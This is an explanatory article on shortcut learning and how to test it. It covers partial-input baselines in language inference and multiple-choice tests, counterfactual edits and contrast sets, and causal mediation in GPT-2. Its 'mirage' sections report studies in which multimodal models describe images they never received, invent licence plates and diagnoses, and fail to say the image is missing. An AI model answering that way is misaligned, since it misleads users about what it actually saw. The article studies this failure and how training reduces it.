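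In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) trained a network on the hypotheses alone for ten datasets. On six of them, it clearly beat always guessing the most common label. On SNLI, it reached 69% accuracy, compared with 34% for that baseline and 89% for the best model at the time that was given both premise and hypothesis. On one dataset, it beat the best published result for full inputs.

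For SNLI, crowd workers saw a premise and wrote one hypothesis for each label, and they developed habits of wording. Elazar and colleagues mention that "no", "sleeping" and "cat" often appeared in contradictions. A network can learn to associate such words with the label without learning anything about inference.

### Could ignore, or does ignore?

Many people drew a conclusion about ordinary models from these results. The argument goes roughly like this:

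1. A model that sees only hypotheses labels most SNLI examples correctly.
2. A model trained on both sentences can learn the same giveaway words.
3. Training rewards any pattern that lowers the error.
4. So the model trained on both sentences ignores the premise.

The first three steps are fine, but the fourth doesn't follow. A model can learn the giveaway words and also learn to read the premise, which would help because the words alone leave about 30% of SNLI examples wrong. In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) compare training a model on this data to teaching a person with examples that happen to allow cheating. If we hide the premises, the person has to cheat, but with the premises in view they may still learn the task properly.

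Srikanth and Rudinger tested whether models use the premise by rewriting it and leaving the hypothesis unchanged. For the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert", the original premise had the girl walking an ox in a green field, so the label was "contradiction". The new premise had her sitting on an ox in the middle of the Sahara, which changed the label to "entailment". They chose mostly examples that a hypothesis-only model had labelled correctly, plus some that a simple word-counting model had labelled correctly. A model that used only the hypothesis would repeat its original answer, which would now be wrong wherever it had been right.

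A RoBERTa model trained on whole examples correctly labeled about 73% of the 300 edited SNLI examples and about 75% of another 300 from a related task with a third sentence. The word-counting model got only 16% and 24% right, so the edits did not just introduce new giveaway words. RoBERTa did much worse when the edit turned "neutral" into "entailment", getting only 42% right. It may be relying on the wording of the hypothesis in those cases, or those edits may be harder. Overall, the model was clearly using the premise.

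Elazar and colleagues tested this on more tasks with a method that takes less work. They replaced the premise with one from a random other example, which should almost always make the right answer "neutral", or its equivalent in other tasks. They counted how often a model gave up its earlier, non-neutral answer.

| Task | Partial-input model's lead over the most common answer | Whole-input models' answers that changed |
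|---|---|---|
| RTE (language inference) | 10.5 points | 97–100% |
| MNLI (language inference) | up to 26 points | 47–82% |
| Three reading comprehension datasets | 32–71 points | above 95% |

So a strong partial-input score poorly predicts what a whole-input model does. Models detected wrong passages in reading comprehension even though the data offered large shortcuts, but they often failed to do the same on MNLI. Elazar and colleagues conclude that reliance on partial inputs depends on the task and the data. This doesn't contradict Srikanth and Rudinger's result, because the follow-up left out SNLI, where the premises are photo captions that overlap a lot and only 70% of the random pairs were really neutral.

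The MNLI result may also look worse than it is. MNLI's writers composed each hypothesis for a particular premise, so a model trained on the dataset has rarely seen two unrelated sentences. If it answers "contradiction" to such a pair, it may have used the premise but chosen the wrong label for unrelated sentences. One of the follow-up's experiments fits this reading. Elazar and colleagues added mismatched pairs to a T5 model's training data, and the share of changed answers rose from 71.5% to 99.7%, while accuracy on ordinary examples stayed at 89.3%. The extra training could have taught the model to use premises, but then one might expect its accuracy on ordinary examples to change too.

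### A failed partial-input test

People also make the opposite mistake, which is to treat a dataset as free of shortcuts because a partial-input model fails on it. Feng and colleagues constructed a counterexample by adding a code word to each premise and each hypothesis, so that the pair of code words gives away the label:

| | Hypothesis has B | Hypothesis has D | Hypothesis has F |
|---|---|---|---|
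| **Premise has A** | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
| **Premise has C** | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
| **Premise has E** | neutral | contradiction | entailment |

Each code word appears once with every label, so the code word from one sentence alone doesn't help predict the label. A model that sees both code words can look up the label and score 100% without understanding any English.

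Feng and colleagues found a milder version of this in SNLI. A BERT model reached 70.1% accuracy with only the hypothesis and 74.6% when it also saw the last noun of the premise. With that noun, it solved 15% of the examples that the hypothesis-only model had failed. For example, given the noun "camera", it correctly labelled "The young boy is crying" a contradiction, because children near cameras in the training captions tend to be smiling. Feng and colleagues call this an artifact. It seems partly like ordinary knowledge about photographs, but it is certainly not inference from the premise.

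### Working out the missing question

A model can also succeed by reconstructing the missing cue. Suppose a multiple-choice test shows only the options "coal", "oil", "natural gas" and "wind". Most people would guess that the question asks for the renewable energy source and pick "wind". That takes some knowledge of energy, so it isn't quite cheating.

Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, gave four language models only the answer options from three well-known tests. In 11 of 12 cases, the models beat the strategy of always picking the most common answer letter, by up to 33 percentage points. The researchers then looked at three explanations:

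- **Memory.** They showed the question with blank options or the same option four times, so that only a model that remembered the correct letter could answer. The models did barely better than the baseline, and only once.
- **Single options.** They asked about each option separately. On two of the tests, this worked less well than showing all the options together, so the models were probably comparing them.
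- **Guessing the question.** They asked each model to write a question for the options and then answer it. This did about as well as answering directly. In a sample from ARC, a school science test, LLaMA-2 picked the right answer after writing an answerable question in 43 cases, and in 42% of those its question meant the same as the original.

Some of the success was probably shallower. HellaSwag, the test with the highest scores, pairs right answers written by people with wrong ones written by a model, so a difference in style could reveal which answer is right.

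Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, repeated the test on 12 newer models, each with and without step-by-step reasoning. GPT-5 got 55.7% of ARC questions right from the options alone. When models tried to guess the missing question, their guess matched the original 83% of the time if they answered correctly and 9% of the time if they answered wrongly. This suggests that guessing the question helps models find the answer, but the effect could partly run in the other direction. If a model picks the right option because of some cue and then makes up a question to fit it, that question is also more likely to match the original.

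The written reasoning also revealed some shortcuts. On a question about exothermic reactions, Gemini 2.5 Pro received the options "car engine", "refrigerator", "frying pan" and "glass bottle", and picked the engine because the others belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model picked the glass bottle. The original question was flawed because its right answer stood out for an irrelevant reason.

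### Mirages

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) ran a partial-input test on models that handle both images and text. They asked the models about images without supplying them. They call it a mirage when a model describes the missing image without expressing any doubt.

GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and other models received 200 questions in 20 categories, such as "What is the license plate number shown?", without images or further instructions. Every model gave mirages, answers that describe an image it never received, more than 60% of the time on average. Gemini 3 Pro reported a Texas number plate, "BYR 3342". Asked about a tissue slide, GPT-5 described a kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle. With a common instruction to base their statements on the visual evidence, most of the models produced mirages 90–100% of the time.

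A second experiment measured how much of the models' usual accuracy survived without images. It covered Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and two generations of Gemini Pro (2.5 and 3) on six benchmarks: MMMU-Pro, Video-MMMU and Video-MME, which are general, and VQA-RAD, MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM, which are medical or biological. The result is the mirage score:

mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images

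The models averaged 70–80%. Benchmark averages ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical benchmarks towards the top. Asadi and colleagues also report that accuracy without images was always greater than the accuracy that images added.

Both comparisons give credit for lucky guesses. The VQA-RAD questions all have yes-or-no answers, so a coin gets half of them right. A model that scored 75% with images and flipped a coin without them would have a mirage score of 67%. Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Reward, Different Skills*, subtract the accuracy *c* expected from chance:

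corrected score = (accuracy without images − c) / (accuracy with images − c)

For one small model, two benchmarks had similar values before the correction, 0.83 and 0.85, but 0.27 and 0.66 after it. The same correction lowers GPT-5.1's score on MedXpertQA-MM, which has five options per question, from 67% to about 52%, which is still high for answering without seeing the images.

Asadi and colleagues also ran the other version of the partial-input test, training a text-only language model with 3 billion weights on 100,000 questions about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On a held-out test from the same collection, called ReXVQA, it beat all the leading image models and scored over 10% higher than radiologists on average. The radiologists had not trained on the collection's questions, so the result is weak evidence about medical skill, but it is very good evidence that the answers can be predicted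 from the text of the questions.

*MMGist* (2026) traces the problem in other benchmarks to wording that leaves only one plausible answer and to questions that general knowledge can answer. It found that models given only the text got 66.7% right on AI2D, a test about diagrams, and 51.2% on MMMU. Removing questions that language models can answer without the image, as MMStar does, seems to help. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) found that a pool of models was exactly as accurate without the image as with it on 20.2% of MMStar's questions, compared with about 17% expected from coincidence alone.

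### Do the models look when there is an image?

Asadi and colleagues say they don't claim that models never use images, and their data show fairly clearly that they do. They removed every question that GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro or Gemini 3 Pro had answered correctly without its image, then tested the models on the remaining questions with images. The table gives GPT-5.1's accuracy.

| Benchmark | All questions, no images | All questions, with images | Remaining questions, with images |
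|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 47.9% | 76.0% | 67.1% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 43.9% | 65.5% | 41.1% |
| MicroVQA | 43.8% | 61.5% | 15.4% |

GPT-5.1 had answered all the remaining questions wrong without images. With images, it answered two-thirds of those from MMMU-Pro correctly, far more than guessing again would achieve. The MicroVQA result is less reassuring, because 15.4% accuracy is below the 20% expected from random guessing among five options.

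The procedure removed about three-quarters of each benchmark, which makes the benchmarks look worse than they are. If three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on 49% of the questions, even if the text contained no hint. So a question's removal doesn't mean the text gave the answer away.

Images mattered in other experiments too. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), adding the image back raised the average accuracy of six open models by 16 to 45 percentage points. Ye and colleagues paired images that share a question but have different right answers, so a model that ignores the image gets at least one of each pair wrong. Even their 3-billion-parameter model got both right for 45.5% of pairs when the question asked for the coordinates of a named point.

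They also trained copies of this model on geometry problems with a plain grey picture in place of every diagram. When tested with the diagrams restored, these copies improved about half as much as copies trained with the real diagrams. The grey-picture copies hardly improved when tested without diagrams. So a model can learn from training in which images are useless and still depend on images afterwards.

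This doesn't show whether a model used the image to answer a particular question. If it gives the same correct answer with and without an X-ray, it may have used the X-ray in the first case and guessed in the second.

### Filling in a likely image

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, published in October, trace mirages to the way developers train these models. In training, a model assigns probabilities to possible answers and receives a penalty that shrinks as the probability of the right one grows. They prove that the best possible model that ignores images has an average penalty only slightly higher than the best model overall when the text already predicts the answer well. The difference is

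I(A; V | Q) = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V)

where *A* is the answer, *V* the image and *Q* the question. *H* measures the uncertainty that remains about the answer, and *I* is how much of it the image removes. Suppose the image always settles a yes-or-no question. If the text leaves the answer at 50–50, the image is worth 1 bit. If the text already makes "no" 95% likely, it is worth only 0.29 bits, so there is much less pressure to look. But the pressure never disappears as long as the image adds something, which fits the evidence that models do use images.

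The second part of the explanation concerns absent images. Ordinary training data always include the right image, so nothing in training determines how a model should respond without one. Ahmed and colleagues suppose that it fills the gap by averaging over the images that would usually accompany the question:

p(a | q, no image) = ∫ p(a | q, v) p̂(v | q) dv

Here p̂(v | q) is how likely image *v* is, given question *q*. If one kind of image is much more likely than the others, the model's answer is close to the one it would give for that kind of image. This is the conditional version of "missing" that Frye and colleagues defended, except that the model itself supplies the replacement value.

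Mirages in medicine lean towards disease. Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose five kinds of medical image, 200 times each, without supplying the images. In total, illnesses such as heart attacks and melanoma were far more common than normal findings. Something like an image inside the model would explain this bias, because people publish and ask about images that show something wrong. But the bias could also come from medical text, without any such internal image.

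Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) propose in *Mirage Probes* that a model without the image sometimes answers from the text alone and sometimes forms a false internal image. They trained simple classifiers on two models' activations, recorded with the image present, to predict whether each model would respond similarly without it. The classifiers were right 72–75% of the time on radiology questions, compared with 50% for guessing. They were less accurate on two other benchmarks, where the text reveals more about the answer. Ben-Levi and colleagues take this difference as a sign of two mechanisms, but call this a hypothesis because they did not test it by changing the activations.

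### Failing to report a missing image

A model that reads images well can still fail to notice or mention that one is missing. Asadi and colleagues' 200 open questions are better evidence of this failure than their mirage scores. In the multiple-choice benchmarks, the model was told to select exactly one answer, so it couldn't object without disobeying. In the open questions, the model was free to say that it saw no image, but it usually failed to do so.

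Results still depend heavily on the prompt's wording. Asadi and colleagues found that models noticed missing images more often in the companies' chat apps than through the API, but adding "Number of attachments: 1" largely removed the difference. GPT-5.1 also scored lower on three benchmarks when told that the image was missing and asked for a best guess. They interpret this as a sign that the model has two ways of working, one of which uses hidden patterns that it doesn't use when openly guessing. The lower scores could also be an effect of the extra instruction, which asked for a written reason as well. In either case, asking a model to guess may fail to identify some questions that it can answer without an image.

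Ahmed and colleagues show that training can change this behaviour. They trained ten image models to decline when the picture was blank or had nothing to do with the question. Before training, the models answered between 45% and 88% of such questions as if the picture fitted. Afterwards, they did so for between 3% and 18%. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the rate on blank pictures fell from 73.9% to 0.4%, averaged over four training runs. However, the share of questions it declined when given the right picture rose from 2.6% to 14.8%. When the picture was wrong but of the right kind, such as another patient's X-ray, the model still answered 24.4% of the time as if nothing were wrong.

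One of their comparisons shows that a model can improve at reading images while getting worse at reporting that the right image is missing. When they trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B only on questions with the right pictures, its accuracy on such questions rose from 49.0% to 56.2%, but its mirage rate on blank and wrong pictures rose from 44.7% to 96.4%.

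## Changing a cue to another value instead of deleting it

A sentence with a gap, or a question about a missing image, is an unusual input for a model. An evaluator can often avoid such inputs by making a counterfactual edit, a small change that gives a cue another plausible value and leaves the rest of the input alone. On an X-ray, for example, an evaluator could replace one hospital's metal token with the other's instead of covering it with a grey square.

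Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid crowd workers to make thousands of such edits. One film review described "one of the worst ever scenes in a sports movie" and gave 3 stars out of 10. A worker changed "worst" to "wildest" and the 3 to an 8, which made the review clearly positive and kept it in ordinary English. Deleting the same cues would leave "one of the ever scenes in a sports movie" and a rating of "stars out of 10". Hardly anyone writes like that, and the review would no longer be clearly positive or negative.

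An edit always measures the effect of the original value relative to the new one. Changing "worst" to "best" might move a model's answer further than changing it to "wildest", and neither edit measures the effect of having no opinion word.

### Edits that should and should not change the answer

Some edits change the right answer and others do not, so a failure means something different in each case. The second example below is from *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021).

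| Edit | Right answer | Failure | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| "worst" to "wildest" | Changes | The model keeps its old answer | It gives the edited words too little weight |
| "tasty Mexican food" to "tasty Indian food" | Stays the same | The model changes its answer | It relies on a cue that should not matter |

An evaluator needs some tests where changing the cue should change the model's answer and some where it shouldn't. A model that calls every review positive would pass all the tests where the answer should stay the same, and a model that reacts to any change would pass many of the others.

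The task determines which kind an edit belongs to. Veitch and colleagues point out that using a film's genre to predict its rating may be reasonable in some applications. Similarly, the hospital token was real evidence about pneumonia in the two hospitals' collection, but a developer who plans to sell the classifier to other hospitals would want it to ignore the token.

### Contrast sets

*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) turned edits of the first kind into a general testing method. For each of ten datasets, researchers who knew it well, and had often created it, edited some of the test examples by hand, usually to change the right answer. The edited versions of one example form its contrast set. A model counts as consistent on a set only if it gets the original and every edited version right. For most of the datasets,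 making 1,000 edited examples took 17 to 50 hours of work.

| Task | Original examples | Edited examples | Consistent sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (BERT) | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| Yes-or-no questions (RoBERTa) | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| Who or what a phrase refers to (XLNet) | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9 |
| Which word a phrase belongs to (a parser) | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |

The edited examples might have been harder or badly made. To check, Gardner and colleagues answered examples from four of the datasets themselves, with nobody answering their own edits. Their scores fell by 0.4 to 6.8 points, while the models' scores on the same datasets fell by 4.6 to 15.2. Bad editing is therefore unlikely to explain most of the drop, although text that is easy for people can still be unfamiliar to a model.

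The parser's result is especially informative. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the phrase beginning with "with" belongs to "talks". If the sentence ends "with great urgency" instead, the phrase belongs to "demanded". The scores in the table imply that the parser got exactly one sentence right in about 76% of the pairs. We would expect this if it mostly chose by the words before the phrase and ignored the phrase. Disturbance is a poor explanation here because both sentences are ordinary.

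Passing a contrast set is weaker evidence than failing one. Gardner and colleagues say that contrast sets have only "negative predictive power", because experts can write only a few of the many possible inputs close to an example. A model may get those few right and still fail on others.

### How an edit can go wrong

Some edits produce combinations that nobody would write. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from an automatic method that swapped words for their opposites. A happy customer had written that "unfortunately" they had to rent a games console to play a game, but couldn't wait to buy it. The method changed "unfortunately" to "fortunately", which sounds odd and leaves the review as positive as before. Howard and colleagues instead had a language model write a new sentence around the main nouns of the old one. The new sentences read better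 and made good training data, but they are less suitable for testing one cue because so much else changes.

Even a fluent edit can change several properties at once. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, studied reward models, which score a language model's responses and often guide its training. They asked GPT-4o to change the sentiment of a text and nothing else, but it nearly always corrected the typos too. Their remedy is to rewrite the text twice. Suppose that a reward model gives 2 points for positive sentiment and 1 point for clean spelling:

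| Version | Sentiment | Spelling | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Negative | Typos | 0 |
| Rewrite | Positive | Clean | 3 |
| Rewrite of the rewrite | Negative | Clean | 1 |

Comparing the original with the rewrite gives an estimated sentiment effect of 3 points. Comparing the two rewrites gives the correct estimate of 2 points because GPT-4o cleaned up both texts. The method assumes that the unwanted changes are the same in both directions and that their effect on the score does not depend on sentiment. If GPT-4o made texts longer only when it made them positive, the comparison would still count the effect of length as an effect of sentiment.

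Human edits can also be detectable. Kaushik and colleagues trained BERT to tell edited film reviews from originals, and it was right 77.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Editors disagree about where the cue is, too. Two workers edited each review, and on average, both changed only about a quarter of the positions that either changed. The overlap was 42% for reviews of up to 50 words and 16% for the longest ones. Two evaluators who change the sentiment of the same long review may therefore run rather different tests.

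### Training on edited examples

Kaushik and colleagues collected their edits mainly for counterfactual data augmentation, which means training a model on original examples together with edited versions of them. The workers had to edit each text so that the opposite label became correct, keep it coherent and avoid unnecessary changes. Editing a film review took about five minutes and paid 65 cents.

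The table compares an SVM, which here classifies a review by the words it contains; a Bi-LSTM, an older kind of neural network; and BERT. Each pair of numbers gives accuracy on original and edited test reviews.

| Training reviews | SVM | Bi-LSTM | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 originals | 80.0 / 51.0 | 79.3 / 55.7 | 87.4 / 82.2 |
| 3,400 originals | 85.1 / 54.3 | 80.4 / 59.6 | 90.2 / 86.1 |
| 1,700 originals and 1,700 edited | 83.7 / 87.3 | 81.5 / 92.0 | 88.5 / 95.1 |

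Models trained only on the original reviews had learned, for example, that "horror" signals a negative review and "romantic" a positive one. The workers had no reason to change a film's genre when they reversed a review's sentiment, so in the combined data each horror review appears once as negative and once as positive, and "horror" no longer predicts the label.

The Bi-LSTM that scored 92.0% on edited reviews is a different model from the one that scored 55.7%, so, as with ROAR, its higher score does not show what the other model understood.

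Part of the improvement could also come from learning the editors' habits, since the same pool of workers edited the training and test reviews. But training on the combined data instead of 3,400 originals raised BERT's accuracy on other people's writing too, from 80.0% to 85.1% on Amazon reviews and from 85.3% to 89.4% on Yelp reviews.

Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining the Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, tested whether the edited words really were the ones that ought to matter. They replaced words in the training reviews with random words, either the words that editors had changed or all the others, and trained new models:

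| Words replaced in training | SVM, film reviews | SVM, Yelp | BERT, film reviews | BERT, Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words the editors had changed | −11 | −28.7 | −18.4 | −31.4 |
| All other words | −10 | +1.5 | −16.1 | −13.6 |

On film reviews, noise in the edited words and noise in the other words lowered accuracy by similar amounts. On Yelp, noise in the edited words did much more damage, as one would expect if opinion words work for any product and the other words reflect film reviewers' habits. BERT also lost accuracy on Yelp when the other words were random, so those words were of some use to it. The pattern did not appear when the words were selected using attention or gradients instead of by people.

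A small linear model helps to explain the result. Suppose that *x*₁ causes the label *y*, and that *x*₂ has no effect on *y* but shares a cause with *x*₁:

x₁ = z + u₁,  x₂ = z + u₂,  y = x₁ + u₃

Here *z* and the three *u* terms are independent random numbers with variance 1. The best linear model gives *x*₁ a weight of 1 and *x*₂ a weight of 0. If we add noise with variance 1 to *x*₁, the best weights become 0.6 and 0.2, because *x*₂ now helps estimate the true value of *x*₁. Damaging a valid cue in the training data can therefore make a new model rely on an irrelevant one.

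### Edits of only one feature

Training on edits does not always help. In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) trained RoBERTa on 8,300 pairs of sentences, most of them edited by Kaushik and colleagues' workers, and compared it with RoBERTa trained on 8,300 ordinary pairs. The edited data gave no advantage on MNLI, which has the same task but draws on other kinds of text. The edits did help compared with training on the 1,700 unedited originals alone. The edited set was less varied than the ordinary set, with 42,500 different four-word sequences compared with 60,200. If editing an example takes as long as writing a new one, Huang and colleagues see no obvious reason to collect edits for training.

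Joshi and He (2021) explain in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* how edits can even do harm. In their linear model, the label *y* is 1 or −1, and each feature equals *y* times a fixed number, plus random noise with variance 1. Some features are robust, meaning their relation to the label holds everywhere. Others are spurious and may stop predicting the label in new data.

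Take two robust features, *r*₁ and *r*₂, and one spurious feature, *s*, with fixed numbers 0.5, 0.87 and 1. An editor who flips the label should ideally move both robust features to values typical of the other label. Suppose the editor moves only *r*₁. Every example then appears twice, with the same *r*₂ and *s* but opposite labels. Across the combined data, *r*₂ looks just as useless as *s*, and the trained model ignores both:

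| Training data | Weights on *r*₁, *r*₂, *s* | Accuracy while *s* predicts the label | Accuracy once *s* is pure noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 0.17, 0.29, 0.33 | 92% | 76% |
| Originals and edits of *r*₁ | 0.40, 0, 0 | 69% | 69% |
| Originals and edits of *r*₁ and *r*₂ | 0.25, 0.43, 0 | 84% | 84% |

The incomplete edits do remove the model's reliance on *s*, but they also remove its reliance on *r*₂, which was the better of the two robust features. The model ends up worse than one with no edits at all, even in new data where *s* is useless. With these settings, that happens whenever the square of *r*₁'s number is below 0.5. (Joshi and He put the threshold at 0.767, but their proof leaves out the correlation between *r*₁ and *r*₂.)

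Something similar happened with real sentences. Joshi and He sorted the edits by type, such as inserting words, swapping single words or adding a negation, and trained RoBERTa on one type at a time. After training on insertions, it got 79.3% right on other insertions, compared with 74.9% after training on the same amount of ordinary data. But it did worse than after ordinary training on swapped words (67.8% compared with 75.2%) and negations (55.0% compared with 69.3%). This loss of accuracy mostly disappeared when edits made up only a tenth of a larger training set.

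Workers' habits can also strengthen a shortcut. The edits made words like "not" a stronger sign of a contradiction than in the original data. One test adds "and false is not true" to the second sentence, which doesn't change the right answer. Models trained on edits scored 49.6% on this test, compared with 57.5% for models trained on ordinary data.

These results need not conflict with the gains on film reviews. Opinion words may be most of what matters in a review, and editors change many of them at once. A pair of sentences can differ in actions, numbers, places or people, but a small edit usually changes only one of these.

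### Counterfactual invariance

Veitch and colleagues give a precise definition of ignoring a property. Let *X*(*z*) be the input as it would have been if property *Z* had the value *z* and everything else had stayed the same. A model *f* is counterfactually invariant to *Z* if

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′))

for all values *z* and *z′*, leaving aside cases that have zero probability. A classifier that is invariant to the hospital token gives the same answer whichever token is on the X-ray.

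Nobody can observe the same patient's X-ray from both hospitals, and good edits can be hard to make, so Veitch and colleagues looked for signs of invariance in ordinary data. The right sign depends on whether the input causes the label or the label causes the input.

In film reviews, for example, the label causes the text, because reviewers write what they think of a film and the star rating records that opinion. Suppose that 80% of comedies and 40% of horror films get good ratings, and that a model that ignores genre correctly predicts 90% of the good ratings and 90% of the bad ratings in each genre. It will predict a good rating for 74% of comedies and 42% of horror films. This difference is not a sign of bias, because more of the comedies really are good. The correct check compares the genres within each label. Among films with good ratings, the model should predict "good" equally often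 for both genres, and it does, at 90%.

Votes on whether a product review is helpful work the other way, since people read the text before they vote. Suppose that book buyers write more cheerful reviews than other customers and also vote more generously. A model that ignores sentiment might judge a review by how detailed it is. If cheerful and gloomy reviews are equally detailed, the model should predict helpfulness equally often for both. But it may not do so within each label, because cheerful reviews needed less detail to collect the same number of votes. (If the link between sentiment and votes came from how someone selected the data, the check within each label could be the right one here too.)

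Using the wrong check in training can make a model more sensitive to the cue. Veitch and colleagues trained BERT to recognise a product's category from its reviews, a task in which the label causes the text. They penalised differences in how BERT handled positive and negative reviews. When the penalty ignored the label, BERT became more sensitive to swapped opinion words.

Swapping the token on individual images tests whether a classifier relies on it more directly than comparing the classifier's predictions between hospitals, provided that the swap looks natural. Pneumonia affects how an X-ray looks, and the pneumonia label was far more common at Mount Sinai, so even a classifier that ignored the token should report pneumonia more often there.

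Invariance also has a drawback. An enthusiastic reviewer may write a longer, more detailed review, which readers may find more helpful. A model that is invariant to sentiment has to ignore the extra detail, even if that detail is useful in every setting.

Edited training data may also fail to produce invariance. In *Bias Challenges in Counterfactual Data Augmentation*, Mouli, Zhou and Ribeiro (2022) consider editors who guess the most likely background of a text. In their example, 90% of reviewers are sincere and 10% are sarcastic. A sarcastic reviewer writes cheerfully about a product they dislike and neutrally about one they like. Given a cheerful review, an editor will assume that the reviewer is sincere and write a negative version. But if the reviewer was being sarcastic, they would have written a neutral review had they liked the product. A model trained on the cheerful and negative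 versions may therefore still treat the neutral one differently. This problem disappears if the training data include neutral reviews with the same content, because an editor would write cheerful versions of those. Mouli and colleagues prove that the problem can occur more generally, and suggest giving editors several likely backgrounds to work from.

### Edits written by language models

Language models can now write the edits, which makes it practical to edit every input a system receives. In *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (October 2026), Matton, Picard and colleagues use such edits to remove a shortcut without retraining. A second model rewrites the input once for each value of the shortcut, and the system averages the original model's answers to the rewrites.

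Suppose a model judges from a biography whether someone is a surgeon. In its training data, 80% of the surgeons' biographies and 40% of the others use "he", and the rest use "she". For a well-trained model, Matton and colleagues show that

log-odds of the answer = log-odds from the relevant content + λ(s)

where λ(*s*) is the logarithm of how common the value *s* is with one label, divided by how common it is with the other. If the rest of a biography makes "surgeon" exactly 50% likely, the model gives 67% with "he" and 25% with "she". The gap between the two answers shows how strongly this model relies on the pronoun. A simple average gives 46%. The correct 50% requires weights of 0.6 and 0.4, which are the shares of such biographies that use each pronoun.

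In tests on two sets of texts with six language models, the method's results were often close to those of models fine-tuned on data without the shortcut. The method assumes that the editor changes only the shortcut and produces texts that could have appeared in the model's training data. Matton and colleagues prefer averaging over all values of the shortcut to using one neutral version, because a neutral value may not exist.

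Real editors fall short of this ideal. *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026) reports that language models sometimes return the text unchanged, add a "not" that fails to change the label, or write something that contradicts itself. *iFlip* (2026) finds that a single attempt often fails to change the label, and that giving the model feedback over several rounds improves the results.

But these papers often use "valid" in a different sense from Gardner and colleagues. *iFlip* defines a counterfactual example as a minimal edit that alters a model's prediction, and *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) likewise counts how often a classifier's label flips. This is reasonable for finding out what would change a model's answer, but it doesn't work for choosing test examples, because keeping only the edits that flip the answer discards the cases where the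 model wrongly ignored a change. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* also measures how many of the changes fall on words that people had marked as evidence, which is a more independent check. *Truth or Twist?* (2025) went further and had people read edited texts and label them themselves.

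## Tracing a cue's effect through the model with causal mediation

Swapping one hospital's token for the other's can show that a classifier's answer depends on the token, but it doesn't show which parts of the network carry the effect. Causal mediation analysis, a method from epidemiology and statistics, divides an effect among the routes it takes. A mediator is anything along a route that passes the effect on.

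In *Direct and Indirect Effects*, Pearl (2001) explains mediation with a drug that causes headaches. Patients with headaches tend to take aspirin, which may affect the disease or change how well the drug works. The drug can therefore affect recovery both directly and through aspirin, the mediator. The combined effect is enough to decide whether the drug helps patients overall. But a manufacturer that wants to remove the side effect needs to know whether the drug would still work if it no longer led people to take aspirin.

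### Total, direct and indirect effects

Let Y(x, z) be a patient's recovery, where *x* is 1 with the drug and 0 without it, and *z* is the amount of aspirin. Let Z(1) be the amount this patient would take if given the drug, and Z(0) the amount without it. Averaging over patients, the three effects are:

Total effect = E[Y(1, Z(1))] − E[Y(0, Z(0))]

Natural direct effect = E[Y(1, Z(0))] − E[Y(0, Z(0))]

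Natural indirect effect = E[Y(0, Z(1))] − E[Y(0, Z(0))]

For the direct effect, patients get the drug but take only as much aspirin as they would have taken without it. For the indirect effect, they don't get the drug but take as much aspirin as they would have taken with it. These effects are "natural" because each patient's own habits set the amount of aspirin. (A controlled direct effect instead fixes one amount for everybody.)

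A clinical trial can measure the total effect by giving the drug to a random half of the patients. The direct and indirect effects are much harder to measure, because each combines what a patient does in one situation with what the same patient would have done in another. Pearl points out that nobody can learn how much aspirin an untreated patient would take on the drug without giving that patient the drug. *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects* (Robins and Greenland, 1992) shows that even a randomised crossover trial, in which each patient tries both conditions in turn, cannot separate the two effects without special assumptions.

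A neural network doesn't have this problem. An evaluator can run it on one input, record any activation, and run it again on another input with that activation set to the recorded value. The weights are the same each time, and the first run affects the second only through that value.

### From "nurse" to "man" in GPT-2

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) were the first to apply this method on a large scale to language models, in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*. They studied gender bias in several sizes of GPT-2, using prompts such as "The nurse said that". They measured bias as the probability of "he" as the next word divided by the probability of "she".

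In their example, the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4% after "nurse", a ratio of about 0.14. When they changed "nurse" to "man", the ratio rose to about 13.1. They expressed effects as proportional changes, so the total effect was 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. To measure an indirect effect, they left "nurse" in the prompt but set one neuron or a group of neurons to the values they had with "man". To measure the direct effect, they changed "nurse" to "man" and held the neurons at their "nurse" values.

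The method traces the total effect of this particular swap, part of which comes from the ordinary meaning of "man" rather than from stereotyping. A model that gave "he" and "she" equal chances after "nurse" would still have a total effect of 12.1 if its ratio after "man" was 13.1.

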